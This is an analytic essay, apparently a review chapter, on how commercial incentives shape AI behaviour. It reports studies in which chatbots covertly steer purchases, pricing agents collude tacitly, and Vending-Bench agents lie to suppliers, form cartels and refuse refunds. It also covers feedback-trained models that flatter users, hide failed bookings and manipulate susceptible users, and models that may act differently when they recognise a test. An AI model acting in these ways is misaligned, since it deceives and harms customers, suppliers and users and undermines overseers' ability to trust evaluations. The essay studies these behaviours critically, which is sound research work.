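*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how people respond to recommendations like those the models made in the drug study. In two experiments, with predictions registered in advance, 2,012 frequent eBook readers browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and picked one to receive.

A computer had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. People who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and promotion is the natural explanation for a rate well above that.

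Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions. In three others, it was instructed to persuade participants to choose those books. One of the three had no further conditions, another added a "Sponsored" label and a warning to the participant, and the third also instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

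| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with orders to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

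Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the rise from 22.4% to 26.8% was not statistically significant. The rate rose much more when the model promoted a book in its own words. Salvi and colleagues correctly describe this result as nearly triple the rate under search placement, but the search rate of 22.4% was not significantly above chance. Comparing the result with a more effective search advertisement would probably produce a smaller ratio.

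With labels, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. The fall was not statistically significant, but this does not show that labels have no effect. The reported standard errors give a rough 95% range for the difference, from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about one. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book after an explicit warning.

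Telling the chatbot to conceal its persuasion made it less persuasive, at 40.7%, but harder to catch. Only 14.6% of the people in that group reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded without hiding it. Those who became suspicious were usually right about which books it had promoted (68.0% and 80.1% accuracy respectively). Most people never suspected anything, so user complaints are a poor way for a company or a regulator to find out about this kind of steering.

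To test whether participants had ended up with books they did not want, Salvi and colleagues offered each of them a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, told participants which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in the three groups that had faced persuasion and by 3.2 points in the group where the chatbot had only shown sponsored books first. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

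The chatbot may have found sponsored books that people liked. A fifth of the large catalogue was sponsored, so it would often have included a suitable sponsored book, and the reader would have lost little by choosing it. The stakes were also low, because roughly two-thirds of the participants preferred the offered dollar to the book they had just chosen. Someone paying several hundred dollars for a flight may well be harder to steer, but this experiment cannot show how much harder.

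### Is the model just doing as it is told?

When a sponsor explicitly orders a model to persuade people, the persuasion is mostly planned behaviour. Salvi and colleagues told models to steer people towards certain books, and the models did. But the order did not specify how, and the researchers had to classify the persuasive strategies the models used. If a shop gave its chatbot the same order and the chatbot invented a discount deadline, the shop would have planned the persuasion but not the false deadline.

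The objection is weaker for a soft instruction. A manager who asks a new shop assistant to favour a partner's products probably expects the assistant to mention them first. The manager hasn't said whether a customer should pay double, or asked the assistant to hide the price of the alternative. If the assistant does these things, the instruction is part of the cause, but so are the assistant's own decisions about what the manager left unspecified. The instructions in Wu and colleagues' scenarios left similar decisions to the models.

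Differences between models do not prove this on their own, because Grok's high rate could mean that it follows operators more faithfully than other models do. The effect of the user's apparent wealth is better evidence. If the same model under the same sponsorship cue treats richer and poorer users differently, the cue alone cannot account for the difference. The model must have learned a rule in training about whom to steer, and probably no one at the company wrote that rule down.

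The objection barely applies to the Mount Sinai result, because the models had no order to obey. Obedience could still explain the effect, since advertisements are written to make readers act and a model trained to follow instructions may treat them as weak instructions. But then the model would be obeying a third party that neither its user nor its operator had told it to obey, which is itself a fault.

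Comparing the two studies also suggests that it matters how much is left open to the model. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences within any condition between their five models, which included one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the drug study, results for models from the same three developers ranged from about two points to almost 30. Perhaps models behave much the same under an explicit order but differ in how they treat commercial text when nobody has told them what to do. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and most of the models were different. Salvi and colleagues also had only about 80 people for each model in each condition, too few to detect moderate differences.

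Whether the behaviour counts as planned can also differ between the companies involved. If a retailer uses its system prompt to put sponsored products at the top, the retailer has planned that ranking, but the model's developer may not know about it. If the model then conceals prices, that may surprise both companies.

### Advertisements outside the answer

The more serious objection is that these experiments may not have tested the conditions under which ChatGPT normally shows advertisements. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of the model's input by default. If so, no sponsor's text reaches the model before it answers, and the results show what could happen if that separation weakened, but are not evidence that sponsors can buy ChatGPT's recommendations.

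Tests by eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, give some outside support to OpenAI's account. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both placed a labelled advertisement at the end of the response. The advertisement matched the user's prompt rather than the answer, and the answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertiser. A system that favoured its advertisers in every answer would not do that, but a handful of examples would not expose a slight bias. The finding is a little more believable because it runs against eyeo's commercial interest in making advertisements look intrusive.

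In the same tests, Copilot differed from the other product by writing a sentence connected to the user's prompt and then showing the sponsored content below it. The label still shows users where the advertisement is, but some of the text around it is there to introduce the advertisement.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that the major deployed systems visibly separate commercial content from generated answers. This separation is useful, but a company could put an advertisement in its own box and still let the model read it before writing the answer. In the book experiment, a majority of participants chose sponsored books despite clear "Sponsored" labels, because the model's own sentences persuaded them. Keeping the advertisement out of the model's input protects the answer, but users cannot tell from the screen whether a company has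 done this.

The separation between advertising and the model's input could weaken without a company announcing a change of policy. A search tool might return a page full of marketing copy, adding promotional text to the input even if the chatbot's owner had sold no advertising. A retailer's shopping assistant may have no separation, since the retailer both writes the system prompt and profits from the sale. As an earlier section noted, Google plans to include sponsored recommendations in AI-generated answers, but it is not clear from this whether the model that writes an answer will also read the sponsor's text.

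Researchers are already working on advertisements that blend into the answer. *AdSteer* (2026) presents a method for native advertising, which takes the form of the content around it. In one example, a user asks about the base rate fallacy, and AdSteer adds the sponsor, the website FiveThirtyEight, to a list of further reading that also includes Oxford University Press. In another, a user asks about herbal supplements for bloating, and a sponsored product called BeanAssist appears in a list of recommendations. The older methods in the comparison produced separate promotional sentences, which readers could more easily recognise as advertising. Both examples were selected for the paper, so they show what the method can do at its best, not how often it succeeds.

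Users can also put an advertiser's text into the model's input themselves, for example by sharing an advertisement with ChatGPT and asking whether the product is any good. If the product is a medicine, that conversation resembles the Mount Sinai experiment, except that the user knows the advertisement is there.

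## Agents told to make a profit

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by sending emails, placing orders and setting prices. An agent with a profit target chooses how to reach it, sometimes using methods nobody listed, whereas a shop's chatbot mostly chooses what to say about a sponsor's product. Someone who tells an agent to run a vending machine at a profit probably has popular stock and sensible prices in mind. But refusing refunds, lying to suppliers and fixing prices with a competitor could also raise profit, and an instruction only to make a profit does not rule them out.

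As with sponsor instructions, the exact wording matters, because cheating after a plain request for profit is better evidence of unplanned behaviour than cheating after being told to do whatever it takes.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models do this. Two agents each set one seller's price over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their prompts did not reveal how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer.

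If each unit costs a seller $1, seller A's sales per round in the main version are

100 × w_A / (w_A + w_B + 1)

where each seller's w is e^(4 × (2 − price)). The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. A lower price attracts customers from the other seller, but not all of them, because the products differ slightly. These parameters give the following profits:

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
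|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | $1.473 | $1.473 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Monopoly prices | $1.925 | $1.925 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.925 | $41.2 | $20.0 |

At competitive prices, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. Monopoly prices are those a single owner of both firms would choose. If both sellers are charging monopoly prices, A can gain about $7.50 in one round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if B responds and both then spend a round at competitive prices, A earns about $11.40 less in that round than it would have at monopoly prices, for a net loss of roughly $4. Sellers that expect this response will keep charging monopoly prices, even if they have never communicated.

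Fish and colleagues told the agents to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run" and added one of two reminders. In the profit reminder, they told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the undercutting reminder, they encouraged agents to try risky or aggressive options and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times with GPT-4.

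Prices ended above the competitive level with both reminders. With the undercutting reminder, they averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit reminder, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with the profit reminder also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the undercutting reminder did not tell agents anything they didn't already know.

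The agents wrote notes for themselves between rounds, and some mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the notes mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 3.9 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can hardly explain why the price moved in opposite directions.

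The agents retaliated much less than in the worked example. With the profit reminder, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by an average of only about 1 cent in the next round. If B responded that mildly, A could undercut it and still earn around $40 a round. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the undercutting reminder with one that had the profit reminder, the undercutting agent earned more. So the agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars that would never have happened. But the 1-cent average comes mostly from ordinary price movements, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger response.

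According to economic theory, sellers who care less about future profits should find it harder to sustain high prices. Yet telling the agents to prefer earlier profits lowered the average price only from $1.689 to $1.685. A company could therefore change its prompt for a sensible reason and still misjudge the effect.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but in February 2026 Fish and colleagues found that the results also held for GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports similar behaviour in another kind of market, where agents trading several products divided the market between them. Earlier pricing programs based on Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, could also learn to keep prices high. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. By contrast, a shop can start using a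 language model with a paragraph of instructions.

That shop's owner may not want to collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it assured them it would not. An owner could believe this, see profits rise and conclude that the agent was simply good at pricing.

### A simulated year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, tests agents on a wider range of business decisions. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can message and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

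The system prompt instructs the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and states that it will be judged only on its bank balance. According to the news article *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was also told to do whatever it takes. That is much stronger than the request in the pricing experiment, so the results are weaker evidence about agents with ordinary business instructions.

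The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September. Each model ran the business alone six times, and then all three played four Arena games together. None of them colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input at the time or the model's reasoning showed it inventing the statement deliberately, which excludes ordinary mistakes.

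In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. In another, it took about 21% off the prices it had paid and presented the lower figures as what its previous distributor had charged. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to remove. In its notes, Grok 4.7 set a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

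Lying can clearly make a model money in a single negotiation, but the model with the highest average balance in Andon Labs' tests, GPT-6 Astra, never lied. It averaged $15,515, compared with $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Astra may be a better manager, so the balances do not show how much money honesty costs a given model.

Claude models' price-fixing behaviour changed several times during 2026. In February, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion in Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed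 or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

The goal cannot explain these differences if it stayed the same throughout. Training is the more likely cause, though Arena opponents also varied and a cartel needs a willing partner. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels but still invented price histories, so improvement in one kind of behaviour did not guarantee improvement in another.

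TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar coordination. Opus 5 did not win the round of 24 July, for which TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

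The agents also treated customers badly. Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of its year, and Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. The simulation may encourage this. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the factors that determine sales, but does not mention how the agent treated earlier customers. If refusing a refund never reduces later sales, the agent has no financial reason to pay it, whereas a real shop would risk losing the customer.

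More capable models can also find methods, such as organising a cartel, that weaker ones could not have carried out. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's problems in its shortest run came mostly from confusion. It mistook undelivered orders for delivered ones, failed to restock the machine, decided to close the business and then sent emergency emails about unauthorised fees.

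### A real shop that gave money away

Anthropic and Andon Labs also put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the name Claudius. The agent's prompt, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, included an instruction to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" and a warning that the business would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The quoted phrase also appears in the prompt for Vending-Bench 2.

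Claudius did not pursue profit ruthlessly when it ran a shop for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that the shop lost money over time. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. More capable models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, but people could still manipulate Claudius, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

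Claudius's failures were also unplanned, but the profit target did not cause them. Its training to be helpful probably outweighed the target whenever a customer asked for a discount. An agent can have a profit goal in its prompt and still act mainly on habits from training. Those habits protected Anthropic's customers from unscrupulous sales tactics but cost Anthropic money.

### Breaking rules to reach a target

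Vending-Bench scores models on how much money they make, and its prompt leaves many rules unstated. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) directly tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet a key performance indicator (KPI), the kind of number companies use to judge staff.

Each scenario has two versions. The "mandated" version orders the agent to achieve the KPI result, while the "incentivized" version only pressures it to. In an invented example, a mandated prompt might order a delivery agent to report 98% of parcels as on time. An incentivized prompt might tie the team's budget to punctuality and leave the agent to decide whether to alter the records.

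Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models were at 25% or above. These rates do not separate the two versions, so they cannot show how often pressure alone was enough. The 0.0% result shows that such targets need not lead to violations in these scenarios. Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical, so they did not commit violations simply because they could not recognise the problem. A company could therefore have a model review a plan before carrying it out, although a model under the same pressure might judge the plan more leniently.

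### Do agents behave differently in a simulation?

Opus 4.6 seems to have worked out that its vending business was simulated. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, researchers at Andon Labs saw this as a second reason for the model's behaviour, besides its instructions. If a model treats the exercise as a game, an invented quote is closer to a bluff in poker than to fraud, since no supplier loses money. The model would then behave worse in the simulation than in a real business.

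But a model that recognises a safety test may instead behave better than usual, and the simulation would then make it look safer than it is. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals to collude could reflect a real change in the model or better recognition of what the testers were looking for, and the published counts are not enough to tell which.

Comparing Vending-Bench with Project Vend does not settle the question either. Claudius ran on a much older model than the ones that formed cartels in 2026, and its customers were colleagues who enjoyed tricking it. A fairer comparison would give the same model the same goal in both settings, with similar suppliers and customers. Andon Labs has some of what such a comparison needs. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, which the company monitors for deception, scams and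 other misbehaviour.

Even if models cheat only when they think a business is simulated, they can mistake a real business for a simulated one, because both appear to them as emails, stock lists and bank balances. An agent that made this mistake could send a real supplier the same invented quote it would send a simulated one.

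## Training on approval, clicks and sales

An operator can remove an agent's profit target by deleting a line from its prompt. A habit a model has learned from clicks or sales is harder to remove, because training has changed the model's weights.

### From a click to a reward signal

To train on a product measure, a company records events such as thumbs-ups, clicks or purchases, along with the text that came before each one. It then turns these records into examples of better and worse text, trains a reward model on them, and trains the language model to score higher on that reward model.

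*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train a model that writes advertisements. Advertisers often test several texts for one advertisement while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Meta paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred. The rest of the method was the same as training on preferences from human raters. Meta also tried training a reward model to predict click-through rates directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts.

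Thousands of Facebook users thus rated each text without knowing it, by choosing whether to click, but a click does not show whether the text was accurate. A thumbs-up in a chatbot is just as ambiguous, because the reward model receives the same signal whether the user liked the answer for being correct, for being friendly or for saying what they wanted to hear.

### How a new signal can weaken an old one

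Developers who combine several signals into one reward can add them up with weights:

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The developer's main signal gives the candid answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.50. A new signal, based on user approval, gives them 0.60 and 0.85. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

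0.20 − 0.45w

When w is 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.11. Once w passes about 0.44, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the candid answer's advantage on the main signal has not changed.

Adding a new signal can reduce the old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. Training penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, so changes that serve the new signal can leave less room for changes that serve the old one. A signal with widely spread scores also has more influence than its weight suggests, much as the exam with the widest spread of marks can decide a class ranking.

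Small changes can also add up. If the candid answer leads by 0.20 and three changes to training each reduce that lead by 0.08, it still wins by 0.12 when the developer tests any one change alone. It loses by 0.04 when all three are combined.

How much training then changes a model depends on how hard the developer optimises. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically. If training reaches its optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing scores 0.5 more than correcting the user. With β at 0.5, the model will agree 40% of the time after training. Halving β raises that to 65%.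 At that lower β, a model that agreed only 1% of the time at the start would reach 7%, so a model that is already confident of the facts is much less affected.

Even if corrections score higher on average, strong optimisation can increase agreement when a few agreeable answers have extremely high scores, because it selects the highest-scoring answers. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply this penalty, a developer would presumably need to recognise false claims, which is difficult in open conversation.

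### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had several improvements ready for the model, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal.

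Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account does not include the weights or a test that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up signal therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but we do not know how much.

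Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions without live users. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

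The numbers for the update were favourable, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

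OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it also promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

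*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and put a handful through A/B tests. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

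The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This warning is more specific than the one in OpenAI's account, in which testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result, but they differ on how much OpenAI seems to have known before the launch.

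OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier version from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had also been receiving odd emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The change in HH's training therefore cannot explain all of ChatGPT's flattery that spring.

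### From approval to revenue

A thumbs-up measures approval rather than revenue. In April 2025 it earned OpenAI nothing directly, because the company did not begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT until February 2026. But users who like the answers may come back, and may then subscribe.

By the time of the update, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that returning users show that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable, but returning users are also good for business. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff about intense competition and said that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

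The commercial incentive is easier to see in OpenAI's decision to launch HH than in its use of thumbs-up clicks for training. A charity might also have trained on those clicks, but it would have had less reason to favour a model because users came back to it daily. But OpenAI also wanted people to like the model for reasons other than revenue, so it is only an inference that revenue was the deciding factor.

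### Training on simulated approval

Months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had demonstrated a more extreme version of this problem. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models. The training method needed only separate good and bad examples, which suits a chatbot because most users see one answer and can't compare it with another. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model again.

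In one setting, the model had to make a booking with a tool that failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme, and to leave out the dangers of harmful actions users were considering. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

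Most real users would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This earned the highest average score, because the other 98% scored good advice highly and the 2% rewarded harmful advice. The model could also tell the groups apart by other differences in their descriptions, without a label marking some users as gullible.

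The researchers then tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour did not fall by much. They also had another model remove problematic conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings but instead began to talk people out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

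Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as the original. Adding the safety examples improved some scores but did not fix the behaviour in therapy conversations. A test has little chance of detecting manipulation if none of its questions resemble messages from the users the model has learned to manipulate.

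Williams and colleagues chose the rules for the feedback, and they admit that their setting for advice about risky actions was unrealistic. Their experiments show what training on bad feedback can do, but not how much bad feedback real users give. They got similar results with larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

### How much do people reward agreement?

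Later work on human choices suggests that the average preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. They looked separately at cases where the user was wrong.

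| Dataset | Who chose | Net preference for agreement, all claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Some of the preference for agreement was harmless, because people also liked answers that agreed with correct claims. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that people generally reward flattery.

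The findings are less reassuring about product data. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena users were the most like a chatbot's customers, and they favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8% in low-stakes conversations to 16.3% in high-stakes ones. They were comparing two answers, though, so people who rate a single answer might behave differently. The calculations by Shapira and colleagues suggest that training can turn a modest preference into a large change.

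A company can also introduce the bias without any users. If it asks a grading model to reward qualities such as empathy or supportiveness, the grader may count agreement as a sign of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values because they seemed likely to cause this, then trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the problem seems to depend on which qualities the company asks for.

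Personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training. OpenAI had seen memory sometimes make sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general increase. In its first statement on GPT-4o, the company nevertheless offered more personalisation as part of its response. Letting users choose a blunter personality may well help, but giving the model a detailed profile of their beliefs could make sycophancy worse.

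### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a training signal closer to sales than to approval. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

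El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. A real company could do something similar with customers' comments.

After training, the researchers had the audience choose between messages from the original and trained models. They also had another model, GPT-4o, look for harmful content. These are some of the results for text feedback:

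| Task and harmful content | Model | Win rate against the original | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
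| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Harmful content increased in most cases, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The relative increases look larger than the absolute ones. Llama's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, or about 31 more posts per thousand, which is a much more serious change. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but they came from different runs, the gain from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback.

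Deception also probably did not always help the models succeed. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate barely moved, at 50.1%. On social media, Llama's posts won slightly more often after training, while its disinformation fell. Neither case fits the "bargain" of the paper's title, in which a model gives up honesty for success.

The simulated customers compared two pitches but never received the product, so the model was not penalised for inventing a silicone case. A real buyer could return the case or leave a bad review. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in persuasiveness therefore extended beyond simulated customers, but the check does not show whether false claims contributed to it.

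The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, which had demographic profiles instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by averages of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The automated judge adds further uncertainty because people checked only 20 of its decisions for each type of harm, too few to establish how accurate it is on content that appears in a few per cent of messages.

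In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they rewarded models only for changing another participant's beliefs. The number of different manipulative or otherwise misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and fabrications more than quadrupled. Combining a reward penalty for such strategies with guidance on honest persuasion produced the best compromise between persuasiveness and good behaviour. Developers can therefore train a persuasive model with less deception than the simplest reward produces.

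### Meta's click-trained advertising model

The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes several systems that used advertising performance as a training objective before Meta trained its model, AdLlama, on clicks. AdLlama is more informative than those systems because Meta tested it with real advertisers. It suggests new versions of text an advertiser has already written, and the advertiser decides which to use.

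From February to April 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised advertisers' click-through rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably did increase clicks, but it is unclear by how much. Advertisers given AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests that they liked its output.

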